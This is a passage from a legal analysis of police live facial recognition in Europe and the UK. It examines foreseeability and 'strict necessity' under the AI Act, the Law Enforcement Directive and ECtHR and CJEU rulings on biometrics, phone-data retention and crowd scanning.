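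The claimants argued that the policy still let the police scan almost wherever they liked. Their expert estimated that hotspots and the routes to them covered 85% of London, and later 62% on a narrower calculation. The police put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6%. The High Court refused to admit the expert's reports, reasoning that the area a policy covers has no inherent link with its lawfulness. It dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

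The judges were right that a broad rule can be clear, but their decision shows that foreseeability alone does little to limit police use. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the police scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 operations, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 people. Theft, criminal damage and immigration offences can all put someone on the watchlist for a hotspot. An EU state could not copy this policy, however clearly worded, because Annex II of the AI Act lists no offence like shoplifting and each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority.

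The judgment can also be criticised on foreseeability. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal expected that the location would often, "perhaps always", depend on whether the police had reason to believe that people on the watchlist would be there. The High Court accepted a looser link. A district's police can put a theft suspect they are looking for on the watchlist for any hotspot in the district where theft is a main problem. People wanted by the courts can be on the list for any crime hotspot in London. The judges found this acceptable because the policy as a whole prevented arbitrary decisions. They did not mention *Glukhin*, in which the ECtHR had already called for detailed rules on this technology.

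The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch's fundraising page, *Facial recognition fight*, asks for donations towards an appeal.

### The planned British statute

Britain has no statute written specifically for police use of live facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, data protection law and their own policies. The government now intends to legislate. In June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026), digital rights groups sent the Home Office, the interior ministry, a joint letter listing the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in the law. On 4 November, the ministry published its response to a public consultation, *New legal framework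 for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The same day, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies".

*UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would set rules for police facial recognition in England and Wales. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these systems, supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards. The commissioner is right to raise this, because a statute that created a watchdog but left the rules on watchlists, locations and data deletion to police policy would give the present arrangements a firmer legal basis without making them more precise.

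### The Austrian protester

In March 2023, police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared the picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. He learned of the search only when he asked the police what data they held on him. This account comes from *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published on 30 July 2026 by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed his complaint.

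The police relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which lets them compare identification data. Parliament wrote it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention facial recognition. The interior ministry argued that the section was enough, but the data protection authority disagreed. The Law Enforcement Directive requires national law to state the objectives and purposes of the processing and the data involved, and the CJEU requires a clear and precise legal basis for sensitive data. The police also pointed to safeguards in their internal procedures, but the authority agreed with the complainant that safeguards must be in the law itself.

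epicenter.works concludes that every police search that relied solely on this law since 2020 lacked a legal basis. The authority ruled on one complaint, but its reasoning would apply to the other searches too, since the defect was in the statute. The ministry could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. Whether it has done so is unclear, so the decision may not be final.

The AI Act's ban on live scanning did not apply to this search because it was retrospective. But if a general power to compare identification data does not cover a search for one photographed protester, it can hardly cover live scanning of everyone who attends the protest. The Austrian authority was also stricter than the English courts about where the rules must be set out. The judges in Bridges would have accepted a good, published police policy as law, whereas the safeguards in the Austrian case were internal. EU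 governments would be safer putting at least the main limits in legislation, because Article 5(5) of the AI Act also calls for detailed rules in national law.

### Can detailed rules keep up with technology?

Police forces object that a detailed law may be outdated by the time it takes effect, because legislation takes years and software changes in months. According to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the head of the Metropolitan Police, Mark Rowley, warned that policing will fail if it is not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals.

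The courts have already accepted part of the objection. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a state need not list in detail all the conduct that may lead to surveillance. The High Court similarly thought it unworkable for the London policy to cover every possible situation.

Better software does not change most of the items in the table above, such as which crimes are serious enough to justify a scan, who may be on a watchlist, or how long a scan may last. The match threshold does depend on the software, so the objection is sound there. London's Metropolitan Police raised theirs from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024 alone, faster than any parliament could have amended a statute. A statute can deal with this by requiring the police to set, test and publish a threshold, and leaving the number to a regulation or a published policy. Such documents can change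 quickly. The Metropolitan Police decided to review their policy in March 2024 and had a new one in force by September.

Vague laws can also allow police to adopt new technology without new legislation. Austrian police applied a provision on fingerprints to faces for about six years, and people could not have learned this from the statute. The ECtHR had shown a similar concern in *Gaughran*, where new software changed what the police could do with an old photograph. A law that names the technology and its uses forces the government to return to parliament for new uses, which is partly why a law is required.

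### Is copying the AI Act enough?

If a government copied Article 5's exceptions into a short national statute, the text would probably be precise enough about aims and offences. The Act's 16 offences are far narrower than the Russian list, and a national law can link each to a provision of the criminal code, as it should where an offence has no common European definition.

Article 5(2) requires safeguards "in accordance with the national law", in particular limits on time, place and people. A national law that only repeated those words would refer to limits that appear in neither text. People could not learn from it whether the police may scan for a suspect's friends or use passport photographs, or how long a scan may last. In *Bridges*, the power was unlawful because the rules did not specify who could be on the watchlist or where the police could scan.

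The best defence of a copied law is that a judge or independent authority must approve each use and can fix its place, duration and target. *Zakharov* lends this some support, because the ECtHR accepted that judges can narrow broad statutory terms if they develop a settled interpretation or a consistent practice of checking each request. A new power has no such practice yet, and an authority has little basis for refusing a request if the law gives it no criteria. A short statute could still pass if other legislation, such as a police data protection act or a code of criminal procedure, already regulates watchlists and deletion and clearly applies to live scanning. Otherwise, a court following *Weber* and *Zakharov* would probably find the law too imprecise, even for a search for a murderer.

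## What does "strictly necessary" require?

Even if a law is clear, the police may not need the power it gives them. The AI Act's exceptions for live scanning and Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive both require the use to be "strictly necessary", but neither defines the phrase. The courts have interpreted it alongside related tests of whether a measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate in the strict sense.

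### Four tests and one burglary

Suppose someone breaks into a shop at night, and the police arrest a man whom a neighbour saw nearby. They want his fingerprints.

Taking the man's fingerprints is suitable if it can help solve the burglary, for example because the burglar left a print on the window. If the burglar wore gloves, the man's prints can't help solve it, and the police need a different reason for taking them.

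Taking the prints is necessary if no milder measure would be about as effective. If the shop's camera shows the man's face clearly and he was carrying the stolen cash box when officers stopped him, they can prove the case without his prints. A neighbour's vague memory of a coat would be much less effective, so the police do not have to rely on it instead.

Strict necessity requires the same comparison, but a more rigorous one, with the burden on the police. They must explain why they need this man's prints for this purpose, and the general usefulness of a large fingerprint collection is not a sufficient reason. They must also take no more than the purpose requires. If a fingerprint is enough, they may not swab his mouth for DNA as well.

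A measure can be strictly necessary and still be disproportionate in the strict sense, meaning that its benefit doesn't justify its harm. Suppose the police have a fingerprint from a burgled shop but no suspect, and can match it only by fingerprinting all 5,000 men in the town. Fingerprinting them all would be strictly necessary, but it would treat 5,000 people as possible burglars to solve one break-in. If the burglar had killed the shopkeeper, the balance might be different.

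Courts do not always use "strictly necessary" this consistently. In June 2026 the CJEU ruled in *Centro Petroli Roma*, a case about licences for Italian fuel depots. According to the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the Italian court had to check whether the licence conditions were suited to preventing tax evasion, stayed within what was "strictly necessary", and were proportionate to that aim. The case involved no sensitive data, and the phrase there meant ordinary necessity. The CJEU gives it a stronger meaning in Article 10 of the Directive.

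### "Necessary in a democratic society"

Article 8 of the Convention allows an interference that is "necessary in a democratic society". Since *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the ECtHR has read "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful" or "reasonable". The government has to show that the interference meets a "pressing social need", is proportionate to its aim, and is supported by "relevant and sufficient" reasons. The court considers whether the measure is suitable and whether there are milder alternatives, but it usually weighs all the factors together instead of testing each in turn.

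National authorities make this assessment first, and the margin of appreciation determines how closely the court reviews it. In *S. and Marper* the margin was narrow partly because no other European state gave its police such broad powers to keep fingerprints and DNA. The court added that a state claiming to be a pioneer in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. A state among the first to adopt live biometric identification can expect the same treatment.

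The test can be lenient where states have a wide margin of appreciation. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the ECtHR upheld a ban on political advertising on television. It held that the main question for a general statutory rule is whether parliament stayed within its margin, even if a less restrictive rule was available. A government could cite this ruling to defend a law on live scanning, but the court has been much stricter about secret surveillance.

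The ECtHR set out its strictest test in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016). Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy worked for a Budapest watchdog organisation that criticised the government. In 2011 Hungary set up an anti-terrorism task force within the police, which could secretly search homes, open post and read electronic communications. The task force needed a judge's approval to use these powers when investigating particular crimes, but only the justice minister's approval when gathering intelligence for national security. The minister could authorise 90 days of surveillance and then extend it by another 90, but had no right to know what it had found before deciding on the extension.

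A necessity clause gives little protection if nobody independent tests the claim of necessity against evidence. Hungarian law allowed the task force to use these methods only if it could not get the intelligence in any other way, and its requests had to explain why the surveillance was necessary. The ECtHR still found a violation of Article 8. The task force did not have to present facts linking the people it wanted to watch with a terrorist threat, and a request could name a "range of persons" instead of individuals, so the law could reach virtually anyone in Hungary. The judges also did not regard approval by a minister as an adequate check.

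The European Court of Human Rights held that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in the particular case, to obtain "vital intelligence in an individual operation". The general requirement applies to the power itself, and the particular requirement applies to each use of it. Even if a state has good reason to let the police tap phones, each tap must also be strictly necessary.

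The general part was not new. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the court had accepted secret surveillance only as far as strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions. It now extended the idea to individual operations, acknowledging that "strictly necessary" at first appears to be a different test from the Convention's own wording. It justified the stricter reading by the potential of new surveillance technology to invade privacy. A commentary on the law and policy site Just Security called the finding unexpected, because *Zakharov*, decided five weeks earlier, had not foreshadowed it.

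Later judgments have followed *Szabó* only partly. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), on the bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights required "end-to-end" safeguards, beginning with approval by a body independent of the government. It called for an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, but did not adopt the two-part test from *Szabó*. Bulk interception starts without a target, so a test about individual operations fits it poorly. In *Glukhin* the court went back to asking whether a measure was "necessary in a democratic society", and set a very high bar for live facial recognition.

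The two-part test is therefore safest to cite as authority on covert surveillance of a chosen person. A government that puts up signs beside its cameras would argue that live scanning is not covert. That argument may not help much, because the government would still have to meet the standard from *Glukhin*, which it probably could not do without explaining why the particular operation needed the technology.

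### How the CJEU applies Article 52(1)

The Court of Justice of the European Union assesses the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter separately, and restated them in January 2024 in case C-118/22, on Bulgarian police records. A law must provide for the interference with a right and contain clear and precise rules on its scope. The interference must leave the essence of the right intact, so the authorities cannot have general access to the content of everyone's communications. It must genuinely serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. It must go no further than is strictly necessary, so it fails if a milder measure could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. The court also weighs the importance of the aim against the seriousness of the interference.

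A government has to meet every condition. A very important aim cannot rescue a measure that goes further than the aim requires.

For the weighing, the CJEU ranks public aims. It developed the ranking in cases about phone and internet records.

- National security ranks highest. It covers the most basic interests of the state and society, and includes protection against terrorism.
- Serious crime, together with serious threats to public security, comes next. It can justify serious interferences, though not all those that national security can.
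- Crime in general ranks lowest, and can justify only interferences that are not serious.

In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police investigating the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone wanted the names of people whose SIM cards had been used in the phone since it was stolen. The CJEU allowed such requests for any crime, because a name and address reveal little about a person's life. Records of where someone went and whom they called reveal far more, so the court has allowed access to them only for serious crime.

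Governments have tried to rank some crimes as highly as threats to national security. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), a case brought by a man convicted of murder, the CJEU refused to treat even particularly serious crime that way. A government therefore could not defend scanning for a murderer under the AI Act by invoking national security.

Member states decide which crimes count as serious, within limits. In *Procura della Repubblica presso il Tribunale di Bolzano* (2024), Italian prosecutors wanted phone records to find people who had stolen mobile phones. Italian law allowed this for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The CJEU accepted the threshold, but only if the court approving a request could refuse it where the offence was clearly not serious. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, because an offence that is on the Annex II list and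 carries four years in prison can still cover conduct as different as selling a few pills and importing a container of cocaine.

The CJEU applies the ranking less rigidly elsewhere. In *Landeck* (2024), it did not limit police searches of mobile phones to serious crime, although it considered them a serious interference. In its rulings on Article 10, it treats the seriousness of the offence as one factor among several.

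### The Bulgarian tax case

In five judgments between January 2023 and March 2026, the CJEU explained what Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires. The judgments concern fingerprints, photographs and DNA that police took from suspects or kept afterwards, not facial recognition. But Article 10 applies to every kind of processing, including comparing a face with a database, so the same standard covers it.

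The leading case began when Bulgarian authorities accused a woman, V.S., of joining a criminal group that evaded value added tax through two companies. She refused to let the police take her fingerprints, photograph and DNA. Bulgarian law required the police to collect all three from anyone accused of an intentional, publicly prosecuted offence, which covers almost the whole criminal code. When someone refused, a judge had to authorise the use of force, and saw only the accusation and the form recording the refusal.

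In *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023), case C-205/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this system was in principle contrary to Article 10. The judges read "only" in "only where strictly necessary" to mean that the police could process such data only in a limited number of cases. The French text uses the word "absolute" to describe the necessity, which the judges took to require particular rigour. France objected that other language versions use merely "strictly", but the judges saw no difference in the standard. They also noted that the condition was missing from the European Commission's 2012 proposal, and inferred that the EU's legislators had added it because they wanted more than ordinary necessity.

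An accusation alone did not show strict necessity. Bulgarian police accuse someone only after gathering sufficient evidence of guilt, so they may no longer need the person's fingerprints for that case. They might need them for other cases, but that depends on how serious the suspected offence is, how it happened, any links to other proceedings, and the person's record or individual profile. The Bulgarian court also had to check whether ordinary identity details would serve the purpose.

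The judges required the police to consider how important their specific purpose was, including whether the crime had "a certain degree of seriousness". Strict necessity under Article 10 therefore includes part of the weighing that usually comes last in a proportionality assessment.

The CJEU ruled against V.S. on some points. It accepted that a judge could authorise the collection without examining the evidence against her, if a court could review that evidence later. It also did not think that collecting data from accused people breached the presumption of innocence.

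### Who has to make the assessment

When the case returned to Bulgaria, the Sofia City Court proposed to obtain the full criminal file and decide for itself whether the police needed V.S.'s data. Nikiforov (2024), a legal scholar writing before the CJEU answered, found the rules on this kind of judicial review ambiguous.

In November 2024, the CJEU held in *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti, Glavna direktsia za borba s organiziranata prestapnost* (C-80/23) that the police must assess strict necessity themselves, and that a court cannot do it in their place. This was partly because people who agreed to give their fingerprints never came before a judge, so a judge could not protect them. If Bulgarian law could not be read as obliging the police to make this assessment, the Sofia court had to reject the police's request.

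The AI Act requires prior authorisation for live biometric identification. On the reasoning in C-80/23, the police must assess necessity before they apply, and the judge then checks their assessment. A government therefore could not leave the whole question of necessity to the judge.

### How long the police may keep the data

Case C-118/22 concerned a Bulgarian man convicted of failing to tell the truth as a witness. He later obtained legal rehabilitation, which removes a conviction from the criminal record, and asked the police to delete his data. Bulgarian law let them keep his fingerprints, photograph and DNA until he died.

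The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that old records can be useful, because a convicted person may commit other offences and a comparison may also clear them of suspicion. But people convicted of intentional offences do not all present the same risk, so one rule for all of them kept some people's data for longer than necessary. Rehabilitation did not by itself oblige the police to delete the data. But in Bulgaria it depended on committing no further intentional offence for a certain period, so it could indicate a lower risk and be a reason for shorter storage. The Court required periodic review, and deletion once storage was no longer strictly necessary, but did not require a fixed maximum period.

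### The Czech deputy minister

The next ruling gave the police more leeway. JH, a Czech deputy minister, had used his influence to get a subsidy approved for an association he knew did not qualify, as MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* recounts. In January 2016, police took his fingerprints, photographed him and swabbed his cheek for DNA, despite his objections. He later received a suspended sentence. A Prague court found the collection unlawful, partly because he had no previous convictions and was unlikely to reoffend, and ordered the police to erase the data. The police appealed.

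In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a law may allow police to collect biometric and genetic data from anyone suspected or accused of an intentional offence. The operative part uses the word "indiscriminate". This looks like a limited retreat from the Bulgarian judgment, because the CJEU made its approval depend on police having a duty to assess each case. Czech law permitted the police to take the data without obliging them to, and Czech courts had required them to look first at the seriousness of the offence, the person's history and the circumstances.

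The judges added that police may have good reason to take fingerprints or DNA even from someone suspected of an economic offence, because the suspect might belong to a criminal organisation involved in other crimes or might flee. The judges also accepted that the legislature can set the criteria for strict necessity in advance, provided the criteria are as demanding as Article 10.

Czech law set no maximum storage period but required a review at least every three years. The CJEU accepted this kind of review but left the Czech court to decide whether three years was appropriate. It also required another review within a reasonable time when a person's criminal status changes in a way that matters for the storage, as might happen after an acquittal.

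The police had relied on unpublished internal guidelines. Those guidelines did not make the storage unlawful, but the police could not use them to prove that they had complied with the law. If challenged, the police would have to show strict necessity without relying on them. The CJEU also allowed accessible case law to make a statute's conditions more precise, which is somewhat more generous than the Austrian data protection authority's approach.

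The ruling is also relevant to watchlists. The CJEU reiterated that police may not keep processing data they had no legitimate purpose for collecting. A force that photographed every suspect without an individual assessment therefore cannot safely use those photos as reference images for facial recognition.

### The Paris protester

In May 2020, Paris police detained a climate activist, HW, for organising a demonstration without notice and for disobedience. He told them who he was but refused to give fingerprints or be photographed. A court acquitted him of the offence that had prompted the request, but he was fined 300 euros for refusing, which is a separate offence in French law.

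The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026) reproduces the ruling of 19 March 2026, known as *Comdribus*. The CJEU held that reasonable suspicion alone does not make it strictly necessary to collect biometric data. National law must define the specific purposes of the collection precisely and require the police to assess each case. It must also oblige them to give reasons each time, so that the person can decide whether to go to court and the court can review the decision. *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim, notes that a court's later review cannot replace those reasons.

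EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling* calls the judgment scathing, but France did not lose entirely. The CJEU held that a state may punish someone for refusing biometric data collection, even if nobody prosecutes the suspected offence, as long as the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate. IE-Forum's *Afname van biometrische gegevens van verdachten, motiveringsplicht en strafbaarstelling van weigering* (2026) explains that the collection must have been strictly necessary when the police proposed it, so a later acquittal does not settle whether it was.

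According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026), a "succinct" statement of reasons is also sufficient, and providing one is not an excessive burden. The risk is that officers will copy the same sentence into every file. A sentence that would fit any suspect does not explain why the police need this suspect's data, and a court should reject it.

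This test does not apply to every police file. In *Darashev*, decided in June 2026, the Bulgarian interior ministry had recorded in an officer's personnel file that he was a suspect in a robbery investigation. The CJEU applied the EU's general data protection rules instead of the Directive because the ministry kept the information to manage staff.

### What the police have to show

Suppose the police want to use live biometric identification to find a man suspected of murder. The purpose would be to find and arrest him for that killing. "Fighting crime" would be too general, because in *JH* the CJEU distinguished the general objectives that bring police work within the Directive from the "specific and real aims" of a particular operation.

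The police would have to assess each person on the watchlist individually. A rule that automatically added everyone suspected of an Annex II offence would, like the Bulgarian law, wrongly treat suspicion as proof of necessity. Annex II offences are more serious than most of those in the Bulgarian code, but the police may already know where some of the suspects live and so may not need biometric identification to find them.

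The police would have to record reasons for each person before the scan. A fugitive cannot receive those reasons in advance, and the CJEU allowed for this by requiring the police to provide reasons within national procedures. Written reasons still allow a judge to check the decision and the person to challenge it later.

The hardest part is to show that milder means would fall short. The police must first satisfy themselves that data outside the sensitive categories, such as an address, a bank card payment or a car registration, would not be enough. They need not try every alternative, but they must show that no other measure could reasonably achieve the aim "just as effectively". A measure that takes months is a poor substitute if a suspect may kill again next week. The police need facts to support this claim, because an officer's statement that facial recognition is faster shows only that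 it is convenient.

### Where the two courts differ

The CJEU applies strict necessity because of the kind of data, whereas the ECtHR applied it in *Szabó* because of the kind of measure. If police openly take a suspect's fingerprints at a station, Article 10 requires strict necessity, but the ECtHR applies the more flexible test of whether the state struck a fair balance. If police secretly tap a phone without collecting biometric data, *Szabó* requires strict necessity, but Article 10 does not unless the calls reveal other sensitive matters, such as a person's health or politics.

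The two courts also leave states different amounts of freedom. The ECtHR can accept a general rule because parliament considered the matter carefully, as it did with political advertising. The CJEU asks whether a milder measure would have worked as well, and a thorough parliamentary debate does not settle that. The ECtHR considers the seriousness of the offence in each case rather than using a fixed ranking of aims, and it often allows states a wider margin when they invoke national security.

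*Zakharov* and C-80/23 also differ on who must assess necessity. In *Zakharov* the ECtHR examined whether the authorising body could verify the suspicion against a person and ask whether less restrictive means would do. A state with strong, well-informed judges could meet that standard even if its police had assessed very little, but it would fail under C-80/23, which requires the police to make their own assessment.

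EU member states must satisfy both the CJEU and the ECtHR, so in practice the stricter rule on each point governs. The United Kingdom is subject only to the ECtHR, although its Data Protection Act 2018 copied the words "strictly necessary" from the Directive. The Directive does not cover national security, and although the CJEU reads that exception narrowly, the ECtHR's two-part test may be the main European limit on an intelligence operation like the one in *Szabó*.

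## Can scanning a crowd to find one person be strictly necessary?

To find a murder suspect in a crowd, the software has to measure the face of every commuter who passes the camera. The police can explain why the suspect is on a watchlist, but they have no such explanation for scanning the commuters. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive protects the commuters' biometric data as much as the suspect's, so the police have to show that scanning the commuters is strictly necessary too.

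Neither European court has decided whether live face scanning can be strictly necessary. The CJEU has dealt with a similar problem in its rulings on phone records. Governments wanted companies to store everyone's records so that investigators could later look up a few people.

### The phone records of a whole population

After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for between six months and two years. This traffic and location data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU declared the directive invalid. It accepted that fighting serious crime is of the utmost importance and may depend on modern techniques, but held that this did not by itself make it necessary to keep everybody's records.

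Some states kept national laws that did much the same. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), which concerned Swedish and British rules, the CJEU held that governments may not order "general and indiscriminate" storage, even to fight serious crime. They may order targeted storage if objective evidence links the people concerned, at least indirectly, to serious crime.

Governments then relied on national security. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws, the CJEU allowed a government to order the storage of everyone's records when the state faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding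 decision. The judges reasoned that such a threat is enough to connect the whole population's data with the aim of protecting national security, but that the general risk of serious crime or unrest does not create such a connection.

Germany argued that its law was much milder. Companies had to keep connection records for ten weeks and location data for four, under strong encryption, and opening them required two authorised people. The CJEU rejected this law too in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), because it still covered practically the whole population. The law exempted only 1,300 bodies, such as telephone counselling services, so companies had to store the records of lawyers, doctors and journalists. Even a few weeks of records can show where people live, where they go and whom they know. Strict access rules did not justify the storage, because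 storing data and accessing it are separate interferences that each need their own justification.

The CJEU has since shown some flexibility. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), it accepted general storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, even for investigating ordinary offences such as online copyright infringement. Companies must keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life. The judges considered what the data could reveal as well as how many people it concerned, and governments could cite that reasoning in a case about facial recognition.

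### Checking everyone's data automatically

One part of the 2020 judgment is closer to face scanning than the rulings on storage are. French law allowed the authorities to have telephone and internet companies run software over all their users' data, looking for patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. The authorities could find out who a person was only after the software found such a pattern.

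In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU held that this screening was an interference regardless of how the authorities later used the data. It was particularly serious, partly because it applied to people whose conduct had no link with terrorism, "even an indirect or remote one". The court allowed it only under the national security exception, for a strictly limited period, and required the criteria to be specific and reliable. Since automated analysis always produces some errors, a person must check each hit before the authorities act against the individual.

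Live biometric identification works in much the same way. Software checks everyone within range against criteria the police have set, and officers look more closely at the few it picks out. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, concluded from the 2020 judgment that the ever-present risk of crime, even serious crime, would probably not justify constant and comprehensive screening of phone data. A camera network that scans for wanted people all year round would face the same objection.

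### The argument against live scanning

Opponents of live scanning can build an argument from these rulings:

1. Scanning a face is a serious interference, even if it produces no match.
2. A live scan covers everyone who passes, including people with no link to the crime, so it is general and indiscriminate.
3. Only a serious threat to national security can justify general and indiscriminate surveillance.
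4. Searching for a murderer or a missing child does not protect national security.

If all four statements are true, most of what Article 5 of the AI Act permits is contrary to the Charter.

The CJEU's ruling in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* makes the statement about murderers hard to dispute. The court held that investigating a murder could not justify storing everyone's phone records, so it is unlikely to justify scanning everyone's face.

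Governments could object that the limit on general surveillance applies only to phone and internet data. The CJEU relied partly on an EU directive that makes electronic communications confidential, and no equivalent directive makes people anonymous in the street. But in *La Quadrature du Net* the court applied the same findings to restrictions under the EU's general data protection rules, so it did not regard them as specific to telephones. The AI Act also makes live scanning an exception to a ban, much as the directive made storage an exception to confidentiality. Governments have stronger replies to the other two statements.

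### Limits of place and time

The AI Act requires limits on where and when the police may scan, so a government can argue that a scan under the Act is targeted. The CJEU accepts that storage of phone records can be targeted by place. States may choose areas with a lot of serious crime, or busy and strategic places such as airports, stations and ports, even without specific signs that anyone is preparing a crime there. Companies may then keep, for a limited time, the records of everyone who uses a phone in those places.

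This is a good reply, because if a government may store the phone data of everyone in a station for weeks, covering everyone in a place is not in itself indiscriminate. A one-day scan of the same station is shorter and reveals less about most of the people there.

The court allowed data storage at stations because stations are vulnerable to serious crime, but that reasoning does not justify every scan that has a boundary. The police scan for a particular suspect because they expect to find him, and a map of high-crime areas does not show that he will be in any of them. They need information that connects him with the place, such as a ticket in his name or a relative who lives nearby. A network covering a whole city could not meet this condition, and neither could a series of one-day approvals that kept the cameras at one station running all year.

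A live scan also immediately checks everyone who passes, whereas stored phone records stay with the company until investigators get approval to look at a particular person's data, and most people's records are never opened. The court has not said whether a government could use automated screening in a small area to fight crime, because the French law applied nationwide and only to terrorism.

### Instant deletion

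Governments also point out that the software deletes unmatched faces within about a second. Opponents can answer that short storage periods did not save the German law in *SpaceNet*. But the CJEU reasoned there that even a small amount of phone data, kept briefly, can reveal a great deal about someone's life. That reasoning does not apply to a face template deleted at once, which reveals almost nothing about a commuter's habits.

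The 2020 ruling on automated screening is a better answer, because the court found a particularly serious interference without relying on how long anyone kept the results. But the judges gave weight to the fact that the data could reveal what people had read online, so they might consider one check of one face less serious.

Deletion therefore probably reduces but does not remove the seriousness of the scan. The German judges reached a similar result on number plates. The size of the reduction depends on the rest of the system. If hundreds of cameras use a watchlist of thousands, the police can follow the people on that list around a city, and deleting everyone else's template does not protect those on the list. A passer-by also cannot confirm that the police have deleted anything, so a nervous protester may still stay away from a march.

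### Bulk interception

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the ECtHR accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards. The court said that intercepting communications and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference, but that the interference becomes more serious in stages as analysts select and read what remains. A government could describe scanning a crowd in the same way, comparing the unmatched faces to the discarded messages.

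The comparison with bulk interception may help a government before the ECtHR, although *Glukhin* demands the highest level of justification for live facial recognition. It has already failed once before the CJEU. In *SpaceNet*, several governments relied on the ECtHR's bulk interception judgments. The CJEU replied that those cases concerned international communications, and that the ECtHR had not ruled on storing a country's domestic phone records or on large-scale interception to investigate crime. The CJEU added that the Convention sets only a minimum for the Charter.

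Bulk interception also serves a different purpose. Intelligence services use it partly to discover unknown threats, and there may be no milder way to do that. Police who scan for a murder suspect already know whom they want, so they usually have milder methods available.

The replies show that not every live scan is general and indiscriminate, but the argument still holds against permanent or city-wide scanning for crime. Whether it holds against a short scan in a small area depends on the scan's aim.

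### Victims and missing people

The case for scanning is strong when someone has abducted a child. The crime is serious and continuing, and a slower method may find the child too late. The CJEU has also held that, after a disappearance, authorities may order companies to preserve phone data connected with the place where the person vanished, including data about people whom nobody suspects. Scanning faces at the station where the child was last seen, or along the kidnapper's probable route, relies on the same kind of link between a place and a disappearance.

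The limits still apply in an emergency. States have a duty to protect children from violence, but the court held that this duty cannot justify measures that cover practically the entire population without any link to the crime. To scan every station in the country, police would therefore need a reason to believe that the child could be at any of them.

It is less clear whether scanning can be strictly necessary when an adult is missing and nobody suspects a crime. Article 5 mentions missing persons separately from crime victims, but *Recital 33*, the European Commission's online text of the recital on the exceptions, refers to "certain victims of crime including missing persons". The CJEU's ranking of aims does not settle the question, because it covers national security and degrees of crime, and an adult's disappearance may involve neither.

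The sensible test for scanning a crowd to find a missing person is whether that person is in danger. A man with dementia who has wandered off in January may die within hours, and saving his life is at least as important as solving most crimes. If a woman packs a suitcase and leaves her husband, he may report her missing, but she may not want to be found. Scanning for her would interfere with her private life as well as the crowd's. A national law should therefore require facts that suggest a risk to life or health, not just a report that someone has not come home.

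If a state treated the search as a welfare matter, the AI Act's ban would not apply, but the state would gain little. The provision, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, leaves Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force for purposes other than law enforcement. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Getting consent from a whole crowd is unrealistic, and the exception for saving a life applies only if the people whose data the authorities use are incapable of consenting, which the passers-by are not. The state would need a specific law based on a substantial public interest, with safeguards.

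### Attacks and other threats to life

The terrorism exception has the best support in the case law. The AI Act's test for a terrorist threat closely follows the CJEU's wording for threats to national security. Under the 2020 judgment, such a threat can justify screening an entire population's phone data for a limited time. A scan of one airport on the day of an expected attack is much more limited.

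The threat has to be concrete. In *SpaceNet* the CJEU distinguished such a threat from the "general and permanent risk" of disturbances or serious crime. A capital city always faces some risk of terrorism, so the police cannot rely on that risk to scan its main station every day.

If the police do not know who is planning the attack, they have nobody to put on the watchlist. Giannini and Tas, on Verfassungsblog, fear that the police will then scan for people they do not suspect but have merely "targeted", a word the Act does not define. The CJEU allows authorities to track a phone in real time only if they have a valid reason to suspect that its user is involved in terrorism, which suggests that a terrorism watchlist should meet the same condition.

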